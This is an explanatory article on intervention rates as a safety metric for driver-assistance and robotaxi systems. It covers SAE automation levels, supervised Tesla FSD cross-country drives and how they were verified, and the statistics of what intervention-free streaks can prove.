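# Intervention rate as a safety metric for driver-assistance systems, and what drives without an intervention can show

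## What counts as an intervention, and who is responsible for the driving

When a car steers, brakes and accelerates for itself, its intervention rate is the number of times a human supervisor overrides the driving system or takes over from it, divided by the distance driven with the system on. Owners, manufacturers and regulators use the rate as one measure of how safely such cars drive. It has drawn wider attention since late 2025, when several Tesla cars crossed North America with no reported takeover, each with a person at the wheel ready to take over. Two people watching the same drive can count different numbers of interventions.

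In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical everyday takeover. A test car from Waymo, the robotaxi company where they worked, detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The trained operator in the driver's seat judges that the pedestrian is not trying to cross, switches off automated driving and returns the car to its earlier speed.

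An intervention, in the broadest sense, is any act by which the supervisor overrides or takes over from the system, whatever the reason, so the operator's act clearly counts. It is also a disengagement as Schwall and colleagues use the word, because they include every switching-off of automated driving. California's regulations defined the word more narrowly, in terms of safety, and a company reporting to the state could have left this event out. A critical intervention is one that somebody judges necessary to prevent a crash or other danger. The operator probably wouldn't call this takeover critical, but a reviewer might, after noticing a car following close behind and reasoning that the needless slowing could have ended in a rear-end collision.

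An owner who presses the accelerator for a second or two while the system stays on has overridden it without switching it off. A log of disengagements would not include the press, and an owner who thinks of it as a nudge would not report it either. A disengagement can also happen with no intervention before it. For example, a system that loses a camera may switch itself off before the driver has touched anything.

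These choices greatly affect the count. According to Schwall and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety. A company that logged all disengagements would report a far higher rate than one that logged only the safety-related ones, even if their cars were identical.

### What the SAE levels describe

Who is driving does not depend on how often anyone steps in. The usual terms for describing who is driving come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels by what the human and the system each do. At Levels 0 to 2, the human drives. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed together, while the driver watches the road, responds to whatever the system misses and takes over at once when necessary. From Level 3 upward, the system, now called an automated driving system, performs the whole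 driving task while it is on. Level 3 still needs a person in reserve who will take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so it needs nobody in reserve, but it works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a Level 2 system that handles city streets as well as highways. In *Article 39*, a safety dossier written to win European approval, Tesla says the classification is based on its design intent for dividing the work between driver and system, "not the system's technological capability". It adds that a technologically advanced system can remain Level 2 as long as its design requires the driver to supervise.

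According to J3016, the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". Therefore, no amount of driving without interventions can turn a Level 2 system into a Level 4 one. The level changes when the manufacturer designs the feature to do the whole driving task and releases the person in the seat from supervising it. In an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" for the same reason. A manufacturer cannot claim that its car does all the driving if the driver must keep paying attention in case the car makes a mistake. A car that needs such attention is at Level 2 or below.

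A person's role as driver also stays the same when they neglect it. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, iTeh Standards' preview of the technically equivalent international edition, gives the example of a person who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on but is still the driver.

J3016 describes technical roles, not legal responsibility, though the two tend to coincide at Level 2. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver who estimated that he relied on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. He remains responsible under California law for all of that driving.

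Interventions are an ordinary part of driving at Level 2. J3016 lists intervening when necessary among the driver's ongoing duties, and its definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. These features are designed on the assumption that the driver will correct such lapses. Level 4, by contrast, is defined as operation with no expectation that a user will need to intervene.

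### Four human roles

The owner of a Level 2 car is its driver for the whole trip. In J3016, supervising means watching the system, correcting its mistakes and completing any driving it leaves undone. Tesla supports this with driver education and a monitoring system that gives an inattentive driver escalating warnings and finally slows the car to a stop. Owners decide for themselves when to intervene, and may do so out of fear, impatience or a wish for a smoother ride.

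Unlike someone using a driver-assistance system, a trained test driver oversees a prototype that its developers intend for Level 3 or above. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers the training of these drivers. AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends thorough instruction in the system, its operational design domain and control of the vehicle. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's operators as monitoring the system while it is on, without navigating or steering, and preparing to take control if a safety-related conflict arises. California's annual disengagement reports covered test drivers and excluded every system below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The reports therefore did not include interventions by Tesla owners using FSD (Supervised).

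A remote assistant is not in the car and does not drive it. When a driverless car meets a situation it cannot manage, it contacts the assistant, who sends back information or advice, and the car continues to do all the steering and braking. In one of J3016's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo denies that its assistants passively monitor cars to spot trouble. Its staffing figures, reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), support this. About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, which is too few to watch each car.

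Remote assistants' advice still matters to safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its 2026 inquiry into seven companies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's staff how often their assistants help, so outsiders cannot calculate the closest equivalent to an intervention rate for driverless fleets.

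A remote driver operates the steering, brakes and accelerator in real time over a wireless link, which J3016 does not class as automation. Wendling gives the example of a robotaxi that has to cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. If someone in the operations center steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and a vehicle designed to depend on it is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. Nearly all the companies told Markey's office that their remote staff do not drive. Tesla was the exception, with staff who can take control at up to 10 miles per hour. A remote driver who takes over has clearly intervened, but an assistant who answers a question has not overridden the car, even though the trip may have depended on the answer.

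### Unsupervised drives and uninterrupted ones

Strictly, an "unsupervised" drive is one that nobody supervised, though people often use the word for a drive that nobody interrupted. A coast-to-coast trip in a Tesla with no takeovers is a supervised drive with zero interventions, because someone sat at the wheel and was responsible for the car all the way. The demonstration videos in Tesla's dossier also show supervised drives. FSD (Supervised) stays on throughout with no driver interventions, and the road footage from Europe and North America comes from engineering drivers.

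A robotaxi with only a passenger in the back seat is driverless, meaning no human has the job of watching the road in real time. It is still driverless if it requests help from a remote assistant during the trip.

Schwall and colleagues reported supervised and driverless mileage separately. Waymo's cars covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles there between January 2019 and September 2020. During the supervised miles, an operator could prevent a collision that the software would have had. Only the driverless miles, about one in 95 of the total, show directly how the cars performed with nobody in the driver's seat to intervene.

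### The rate, its inverse and exposure

The arithmetic takes one line:

4 interventions ÷ 2,000 miles = 0.002 per mile, or, inverted, 500 miles per intervention.

The rate and its inverse carry the same information. When there are no interventions, the rate is zero and the inverse is undefined, so people instead quote the streak, which is the distance driven with the system on since the last counted intervention.

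Measuring the distance takes as much care as counting the interventions. Exposure is the distance or time over which an event could have occurred, together with its mix of roads and conditions. If software needs one intervention per 1,000 highway miles and one per 50 city miles, an owner who drives 90% of their miles on highways will average about 345 miles per intervention. A neighbor with the same car who drives 90% in the city will average about 55. The sixfold gap comes entirely from where they drive. An owner can also raise the average by switching the system off before a difficult junction, which removes those miles from the calculation along with any intervention they would have required.

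Real fleets have the same problem. FSD (Supervised) covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, and Tesla says somewhat over 700 million of them were off the highway, so the fleet-wide average is weighted toward highway driving. Tesla separates its results by class of road but acknowledges that it cannot adjust the fleet-wide figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which may influence when drivers turn the system on. Waymo's early driverless miles were limited to part of the Phoenix area and to roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less, with no driving in heavy rain or dust storms. A rate measured inside one operational design domain is evidence about that domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles likewise cautions that its disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

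### Human crash rates as a yardstick

Comparisons with human drivers usually start from national crash counts. The latest full set is in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes and its own estimate of all crashes, including those not reported to the police.

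| United States, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per event | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 84 million | – |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 91 million | 59 million |
| Injury crashes (nonfatal) | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Police-reported crashes | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| All crashes, National Safety Council estimate | 13.1 million | 251,000 | 141,000 |

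The last column matters because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. The rate per vehicle is the right comparison for a particular fleet's crashes divided by its miles.

NHTSA has published newer figures for deaths. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for that year at 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one death per 91 million. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which NHTSA released in November, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, or one per 98 million. Part of that apparent drop is seasonal. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, also below the full-year figure, so half-years are best compared with half-years.

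Death rates for human drivers also depend on where, what and how they drive. Estimated deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The national average includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and drunk drivers, and alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30% of traffic deaths in 2024. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be a stricter standard than that average.

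The National Safety Council estimates that more than half of all crashes are missing from the police-reported total, which distorts comparisons of minor crashes. Companies may record far more of these than the police do. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact between a Waymo car and another object, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Comparing a count like that with police-reported crashes makes the automated fleet look worse than it is.

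## Long drives without an intervention: how they were done and recorded

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. No such drive took place that year, as Hurd (2026) recalls in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*. Teslas began to cross the continent with no reported takeover at the end of 2025. Owners, not Tesla, made these drives, and someone supervised each one from the driver's seat.

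### Earlier crossings

In 1995 Navlab, a research vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States while a person worked the pedals. *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, from the AI newsletter AGI Friday, cites this figure as evidence that freeway miles are relatively easy. Around 2010 Google's engineers completed ten 100-mile routes without taking over from the car. In 2015 the parts supplier Delphi sent an automated Audi from San Francisco to New York, with engineers driving a small part of the way.

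Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's cars, said he traveled from San Francisco to New York in 2018 in a modified Toyota Prius, taking over only around stops for rest and fuel. If his account is right, a supervised car crossed the country without an intervention on the open road seven years before a Tesla did.

Tesla's executives did not mention this history. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD successfully completes full coast-to-coast drive with zero interventions*, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, called the first Tesla crossing the "World's first fully autonomous coast-to-coast drive". Three months later, Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) more cautiously described the trip as "one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives". The Tesla owner did make a broader claim than Levandowski, because his count of interventions also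 covered parking and charging stops.

Four supervised Tesla crossings have drawn the most attention. The times below include charging.

| Drive | Distance | Elapsed time | FSD version | Disengagements reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, December 2025 | 2,732 miles | 68 h | 14.2.1.25 | 0 |
| Los Angeles to New York, January 2026 | 3,081 miles | 58 h 22 min | 14.2.2.3 | 1, accidental |
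| New York to Los Angeles, May 2026 | 2,833 miles | 49 h 56 min | 14.3.2 | 0 |
| Vancouver to Halifax, May 2026 | 3,760 miles | 117 h | 14.3.3 | 0 |

### Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach

David Moss, who made the first of these drives, lives in Tacoma, Washington, and sells lidar scanners, which measure distances with lasers. His car was a 2025 Tesla Model 3 with the HW4 computer, also called AI4.

The crossing was part of a longer streak. Moss set out on a road trip on October 28, 2025, and counts the streak from around November 25, when his car received FSD version 14.2 in Raleigh, North Carolina. He told Business Insider that he had driven 18,741 miles on the trip, more than 11,000 of them since the update and without an intervention, according to Supercar Blondie's *Washington Tesla driver says he went 11,000 miles on Full Self-Driving mode*. The streak therefore leaves out up to 7,700 miles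 that he drove on earlier software.

Moss had passed 10,000 miles by December 30, on highways and city streets in 24 states, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove 10,000 Miles Without Human Help* (2025). He was then partway through the crossing, which began at the Tesla Diner in Los Angeles and ended in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, on December 31. Some news reports have since conflated the two into a 10,000-mile crossing, and others have placed the crossing after he reached 10,000 miles.

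The route was mostly freeway and stayed south of the winter weather in the Northeast. Moss reported no disengagements of any kind, even when parking at Superchargers, Tesla's fast-charging stations. The car's mileage data could support that report, but not his further statement that there were no close calls.

The newsletter AGI Friday and one of its readers agree that Moss mostly used ordinary charging stations, but they disagree, mainly about why he once needed a mobile one. AGI Friday wrote that, near the end of the trip, the people involved did not want to risk driving anywhere difficult, so someone followed Moss to a remote spot with a mobile charging station. The reader called this a misrepresentation and linked to Moss's own explanation, that he had visited a test track with no charger. The newsletter then added a note pointing to the reader's objection. Mobile charging is not an intervention,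 but if Moss used it to avoid a difficult drive to a charger, he removed some of the trip's harder miles.

The streak ended in rural Wisconsin in January 2026, after 12,961 miles and 30 states. Snow and single-digit temperatures forced Moss to take over, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026). In some ways the ending is more informative than the miles before it, since it points to conditions that the software could not handle, or in which Moss did not trust it.

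### Los Angeles to New York

Alex Roy, an investor and former automotive journalist, drove the route Musk had named. He and various co-drivers had already tested several earlier versions of FSD on it. This time Warren Ahner, an AI executive, and Paul Pham, a self-driving enthusiast, joined him in a 2024 Model S with the HW4 computer.

They left Redondo Beach on January 20, 2026. Hurd describes a route along Interstate 10 into Arizona, then north to Interstate 40 and on through Oklahoma City and St. Louis. They missed the worst of a Midwestern storm but met snow squalls in the Northeast. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Just Drove From L.A. to NYC With Zero Help* also lists ice, slush and rain. Snow had ended Moss's streak that month, but one drive in each case is too little to show that the newer software handled snow better.

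The reported average speed of 64 miles per hour excludes the 10 hours and 11 minutes the team spent charging. Including charging, the car averaged about 53 miles per hour.

The software disengaged once in 3,081 miles, because Roy accidentally touched the wheel. Roy calls the drive a zero-intervention run, and Hurd writes that the car completed it "entirely without human intervention". Both descriptions are true only if an accidental touch does not count. Under the broad definition, the touch was an intervention. The drive would also have failed the standard Moss set himself, which was no disengagements of any kind.

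There is a good argument for not counting the touch, since it provides no information about the software's mistakes and would not be considered a critical intervention. But someone then has to decide which disengagements were accidental, and others need to see the footage to check that decision. The touch also split the drive into two streaks, the longer of which covered at least 1,540 miles and possibly almost the whole distance.

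At a rest stop in western Pennsylvania, the car left without one member of the team. The others did not want to disengage FSD, so they stayed on it for a 90-minute detour to go back for him. An ordinary driver might well have taken the wheel to find a quicker way back. Hurd attributes the trip's detours to human error as well as weather, and this one did not hide a mistake by the software. But a team willing to accept that much inconvenience to keep the intervention count at zero may also have sat through awkward driving that would have led another driver to step in.

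In early May 2026 another team drove the route in the opposite direction, from the Red Ball Garage in Manhattan to the Portofino Inn in Redondo Beach. These are the traditional endpoints of the Cannonball Run, an unsanctioned race against the clock that dates from the 1970s. According to Tesla North's *Tesla's FSD Just Set a New Cannonball Run Record* (2026), the team reported no disengagements, including when parking. The article names the drivers as Dan Burkland, Zack and Aaron, but TeslaMagz reports that Ryan Zohoury led the drive, with Dillon Burkland and Aaron S. as copilots.

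The team beat Roy's time by about eight and a half hours. However, EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 Cannonball Claim Cuts Roy's Zero-Intervention Record By Eight Hours* (2026) points out that the team drove in spring, with newer software and in a different car model. Their route was also 248 miles shorter, which alone would save about four hours at 60 to 65 miles per hour, or nearly half the difference.

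### Canada and the second streak

Moss had meanwhile started a new streak. In late May 2026, he crossed Canada in a Model 3 with Devin Olsen and Spencer Scott, from Horseshoe Bay, near Vancouver, to Tesla's showroom in Halifax. The route went over the Rocky Mountain passes and across the prairies and the Canadian Shield. In *This Tesla Just Drove Itself From Vancouver to Halifax* (iPhone in Canada, 2026), Olsen said they had met construction, animals on the road, poor weather and bad drivers.

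At one point the car stopped for an automated construction sign that it had mistaken for an ordinary stop sign, and people behind it honked. In Alvarez's *Tesla FSD Supervised completes first coast-to-coast drive across Canada* (2026), Scott says the team "waited it out" until FSD continued. Despite the software's mistake, the intervention count stayed at zero because the crew chose to wait, though a driver in more of a hurry would probably have pressed the accelerator.

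Moss then headed south from the Canadian border toward Mexico. The streak reached 10,000 miles in June, 20,000 on July 27 and 25,000 by August 10. Moss documented these totals with a streak counter that Tesla had added to the car's display in June. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the 25,000-mile total in *特斯拉车主FSD连续零干预行驶超4万公里创纪录* (2026).

The second streak involved several drivers and more than one version of the software. In his post about the 20,000 miles, Moss thanked three people for sharing the driving, so at least four people supervised parts of it. The Canadian crossing used version 14.3.3, and the counter arrived with 14.3.4. Richman (2026) attributes the streak to version 14.2 in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, but that version was used in the first streak. Miles driven before and after a software change are evidence about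 different systems.

Richman also mentions that, to keep going, Moss let the car drive over massive potholes and get turned around in parking lots. Many owners would have corrected these faults, even if none of them was likely to cause a crash.

*Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), by the accessories seller BASENOR, reports that Tesla stated on August 10 that FSD (Supervised) can now drive more than 25,000 miles between interventions. The figure and the date match Moss's streak. If Tesla took the number from that streak, it describes the best result of one enthusiast and his co-drivers. Calculating an average for all owners would require every owner's interventions and miles.

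BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Drives Through All 48 States With Zero Interventions* (2026) reports that another owner drove through all 48 contiguous states in June 2026 without an intervention. Koby Pierce reported a long drive that summer that was partly manual. Pierce and a companion drove a Model 3 with the older HW3 computer from Kentucky to Key West, Florida, then to the northwestern tip of Washington State, up to Prudhoe Bay on Alaska's Arctic coast and home again. Pierce's *America End to End on End-to-End FSD* (2026) puts the trip at 12,750 miles over 23 days, with 12,057 miles (94.6%) on FSD and 693 driven manually.

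Pierce's figure is less impressive than zero interventions, but it comes from a trip that continued after people had driven part of the way. The percentage shows how much of a hard route the drivers chose to drive, or had to drive, themselves. It is not an intervention rate, because the 693 manual miles could reflect a few long stretches or hundreds of brief takeovers.

### What vehicle data and video can confirm

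The main evidence for Moss's totals is the FSD Database, a community tracker built by Omar Qazi, a Tesla influencer who posts as Whole Mars. The tracker collects data directly from owners' cars. Teslarati reports that it logs disengagements to a tenth of a mile, and argues that this separates Moss's figures from casual claims on social media. For the Myrtle Beach crossing, the database showed that Moss had driven his last 10,638.8 miles entirely on FSD.

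Tesla lets outside developers receive data from a car. Its list of measurements, *Available Data*, includes two running totals relevant to a streak. One counts all the miles driven since the car's self-driving statistics last reset, and the other counts only the miles driven on FSD. If both rise by 500 over a day, the car drove all 500 miles on FSD. If the second rises by only 498, somebody drove two miles by hand.

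Tesla introduced these totals on December 12, 2025, for cars with the HW4 computer. Its *Announcements and Changelog* calls them the "only verifiable and authoritative source" of data on FSD use and warns that any other method could give materially inaccurate results. Apps already use vehicle data to separate the two kinds of driving. Tessie, a third-party app for Tesla owners, colors a map of each trip to show which stretches FSD drove, according to its *About Self-Driving Stats*.

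The totals are good for detecting manual miles but much worse for detecting brief interventions. During the drives described here, a car sent its FSD total only after that total had grown by at least a mile. A driver who takes over for a few yards in a parking lot barely changes the difference between the two totals, and a driver who presses the accelerator while FSD stays on may not change it at all. Tesla's list includes the positions of the accelerator and brake pedals, so a tracker could record pedal presses. The list includes neither the driver's force on the steering wheel nor a direct indication of whether FSD is on.

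Moss's first streak began about two and a half weeks before Tesla made the totals available. The totals are cumulative, so a reading in mid-December could still cover the earlier miles, but only if nothing had reset them in between. Tesla says certain software updates can reset the totals, and Moss's car received at least one update that month.

A figure of "100%" may also have been rounded up. If the share is rounded to the nearest whole percent, as many as 53 of 10,638.8 miles could have been driven manually. Moss evidently anticipated this objection, describing his record as "non rounded up actual true 100% intervention free".

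Even perfect vehicle data would leave out most of what matters for safety. The mileage totals cannot show whether the car ran a red light or made another driver swerve, or whether the person in the driver's seat was watching the road.

Video can show these things. Roy filmed his whole drive with two cameras, and the team in Canada filmed continuously while a public tracker followed the car, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised Hits Halfway Mark of Zero Intervention Cross-Canada Drive Challenge* (2026). Moss has less video of his first streak, and his one regret, according to the vendor blog DIY Wrap Club, is that he did not take more photos and videos.

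Footage is useful as a check only if someone watches it. Hurd published his article minutes after Roy's car reached New York, so he could not have reviewed 58 hours of recordings. He had followed the trip through Roy's messages and trusted Roy partly because Roy is "no Tesla loyalist". A reviewer would need continuous recordings that show the driver's hands and feet as well as the road. Two cameras might provide this, depending on where the team pointed them.

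Most of the people who checked these drives wanted them to succeed. Moss publicly thanked Qazi for tracking his streak. Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026) reports that Tesla invited Moss to its Texas factory to make a video about the crossing. Tesla's own page does not explain who verified the trip or how. None of this suggests that Moss invented his results, and vehicle data is much better evidence than his word alone, but it is not an independent audit.

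News coverage has not filled the gap, because reports disagree even on simple facts such as when the Canadian crossing started. They give May 23, May 24 and "Monday", which was May 25. BASENOR reports that the team finished on May 28 after four days and 21 hours on the road. If so, they cannot have started on Monday.

### What the drivers wanted to show, and what sceptics answered

Moss has said that he wanted to show what the software can already do, not to break a record for its own sake. Olsen hoped that the Canadian crossing would "help prove to people where we actually are today" with self-driving cars.

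Roy repeated the same long route with each generation of FSD to see whether it was improving. NIVC, the firm where he is a partner, described the method after an earlier attempt, in *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*. The main measures were the engagement rate (how much of the trip the system drove) and the number of disengagements. Elapsed time would become the main measure only once the car could make the trip without supervision. NIVC wrote that FSD could not yet do this, so it did not regard such drives as proof that nobody needs to be at the wheel.

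The method is a reasonable but imprecise way to compare software versions, because the route stays roughly the same while the weather, traffic and crew change each time. Once a team has reached zero disengagements, the count also cannot show further progress. Tesla now treats the Cannonball Run as a contest for the fastest time, according to BASENOR's *FSD Supervised's Cannonball Milestone* (2026). A drive's time reflects speed and charging more than safety.

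The sceptics mostly accept that the drives took place. Electrek, a news site that has often criticized Tesla's claims about self-driving, writes that anyone with experience of the latest versions knows they can complete such trips without an intervention. It calls the videos "anecdotal evidence at best", because the open question is how reliably FSD can do so over millions of miles. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* is more positive but also cautions against drawing conclusions about safety from so few miles. Zachary Shahan, who wrote it, doubted that he would have had the patience not to intervene.

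Shahan counted Moss's trip as fulfilling Musk's promise, "sort of". His reservations were that Tesla had not made the drive itself and that Moss had finished in South Carolina, not in New York, where driving is harder. Roy's drive three weeks later did finish in New York, but Tesla had not made that drive either.

AGI Friday explains why a supervisor matters even if they never step in. A car might cross the country without trouble only because no child ran into the road that week. If one had, the supervisor could have braked. The newsletter argues that whether someone was watching will matter less once Tesla's cars have covered well over 100 million miles. Human drivers cover roughly 100 million miles per fatality, and that distance is about 4,000 times Moss's second streak.

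The newsletter's argument is a reason not to treat zero interventions as proof that the system can drive without a human, but the drives are still some evidence of its ability. If FSD still typically needed a takeover every few hundred miles, Moss and his co-drivers could hardly have gone 25,000 miles without one, however patient they were. How much more a streak can show depends on the statistics and on how many other attempts ended early and were never publicized.

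### Drives with nobody at the wheel

Tesla gave a different kind of demonstration in June 2025, six months before Moss's crossing. A new Model Y made the short trip from the company's Texas factory to its buyer in the Austin area with nobody inside to correct a mistake. AGI Friday noted six months later that Tesla had not repeated the delivery, and according to an update in April 2026, it still had not.

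Tesla's driverless miles have come from taxis instead. Around the time of Roy's drive, the company began offering Robotaxi rides in Austin without a driver or safety monitor aboard. By September 2026 it put the total at 1 million unsupervised miles, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). That is 40 times the length of Moss's second streak and more direct evidence of how the cars perform with nobody at the wheel. But the miles come from local taxi service, so they don't show how a driverless Tesla would handle a mountain pass in winter or a construction zone in rural Ontario.

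No driverless coast-to-coast drive appears to have followed by December 2026. On the supervised crossings, people also set the destination, plugged in the charging cable and decided whether it was safe to continue through snow. Pierce's car needed 124 charging stops, and someone had to deal with two flat tires. A car with nobody aboard would need either help at every charger or chargers that connect themselves, and it would have to recognize on its own when to stop.

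## What a run of miles without an event can prove statistically

Someone who drives 2,732 miles without intervening has measured an intervention rate of zero, but the system's true rate is almost certainly higher. Even a system that needs an intervention every 5,000 miles on average will complete most 2,732-mile trips without one. A trip without an intervention can therefore only set an upper limit on the true rate, and that limit falls as intervention-free miles add up.

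### The zero-event bound

The usual calculation treats interventions as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Suppose a system needs r interventions per mile. In a very short stretch of road, d miles long, the chance of an intervention is about r × d, so the chance of none is 1 − r × d. A trip of m miles contains m ÷ d such stretches. Multiplying their chances together, and letting the stretches shrink toward zero, gives the probability of a trip with no interventions:

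P(0) = e^(−r × m)

Here e is about 2.718, and r × m is the average number of interventions on a trip of that length. The chance of a trip without an intervention is 37% if that average is 1 and 5% if it is 3.

A test can therefore be as long as the average distance between failures and still record no failures. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, prove a version of this for accidents in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their lemma puts the chance of an accident-free test of that length at 13.5% or more, and the Poisson formula gives the more exact 37%.

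The 95% upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. To find it, set P(0) to 5% and solve for r:

r = 2.996 ÷ m, or about 3 ÷ m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the drives described earlier, it gives these limits:

| Distance without an intervention | Rules out rates above |
|---|---|
| 2,732 miles (Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach) | 1 per 912 miles |
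| 3,760 miles (Vancouver to Halifax) | 1 per 1,255 miles |
| 12,961 miles (Moss's first streak) | 1 per 4,326 miles |
| 25,000 miles (Moss's second streak, by August 10, 2026) | 1 per 8,345 miles |

A trip with no interventions has no critical ones either, so the same limits apply to critical interventions, provided the supervisor stepped in whenever necessary.

The bound is an upper limit on the intervention rate, not an estimate of it. A clean run of 25,000 miles is compatible with one intervention per 8,345 miles, but also with one per million. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of runs that long would be clean. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. The probability that the system is good enough also depends on what people knew about it before the drive.

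The method extends to runs with some events. For k interventions, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer falls to 5%:

e^(−rm) × [1 + rm + (rm)²/2! + … + (rm)^k/k!] = 0.05

The solution for r × m is 3.00 with no interventions, 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. Dividing this value by m, the miles driven, gives the bound on r.

The bound for Roy's drive depends on whether his disputed accidental touch of the steering wheel counts as an intervention. If it does not, his 3,081 miles rule out rates above one intervention per 1,028 miles, but if it does, they rule out only rates above one per 649 miles. One intervention in Moss's 25,000 miles would have loosened the bound from one per 8,345 miles to one per 5,270. A single event changes the result a lot when the count is this low, so the counting rule has to be settled before the drive.

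### Clean trips by luck

The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known rate will complete a crossing. The table uses the 2,732-mile route and assumes the 20 attempts are independent.

| True rate of critical interventions | One attempt is clean | At least one of 20 is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 500 miles | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 6.5% | 74% |
| 1 per 2,000 miles | 26% | 99.7% |
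| 1 per 10,000 miles | 76% | Almost 100% |

A system that needs a critical intervention every 1,000 miles on average is far from ready to drive unsupervised. It would need at least one on more than nine in ten coast-to-coast drives. Yet if 20 owners each tried the trip and only the successful ones posted about it, the public would probably hear of at least one drive without a critical intervention.

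Suppose we want to know whether a system needs an intervention every 1,000 miles or every 10,000. If a single team announces its attempt in advance and succeeds, that is good evidence for the 10,000-mile rate, because success is about 12 times as likely at that rate (76% against 6.5%). Learning only that at least one of 20 teams succeeded is hardly evidence at all, because at least one success is likely at either rate and only 1.35 times as likely at the better one.

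Nobody appears to have published a full list of attempted Tesla crossings, so the number of failures is unknown. Roy's team wrote about an earlier attempt, and in Canada a public tracker followed the car, so a failure there would have been hard to hide. But an owner who gives up after the first intervention has little reason to report it.

Picking the longest streak from a large fleet causes a similar problem. When interventions occur at random, the distances between them vary widely, and a fleet that drives far enough will produce some very long ones. If Tesla owners had needed to intervene every 1,000 miles on average in 2025, their nearly 2 billion miles on FSD (Supervised) would contain about 2 million gaps between interventions. The longest would probably be about 15,000 miles, longer than Moss's first streak.

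The second streak is much harder to attribute to luck. At one intervention per 1,000 miles, the chance that any of the 2 million gaps would reach 25,000 miles is about 1 in 36,000. The chance rises to 5% only if the average is about one intervention per 1,460 miles. Treated as the best result from the whole fleet, the streak therefore rules out only rates above one per 1,460 miles, rather than all rates above one per 8,345. This correction is probably too severe, since few owners drive enough in a year to have any chance of a 25,000-mile streak. The right figure lies between the two, and finding it would require knowing how many owners drove enough to have that chance.

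### Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when a test ends. A coast-to-coast drive has a good one because the route sets the distance before the drive begins. An open-ended streak lasts until the next intervention, and the zero-event bound is still valid for it if the driver commits in advance to reporting that streak, however short it is.

The bound fails when drivers can restart the count after an intervention and report only the streak that succeeds. Suppose a system needs an intervention every 3,000 miles on average. Any one streak has a 3.6% chance of reaching 10,000 miles, but a driver who starts over after each intervention will get there after an average of about 81,000 total miles. Reporting only the final 10,000 miles would seem to rule out any intervention rate above one per 3,338 miles, including the system's actual rate.

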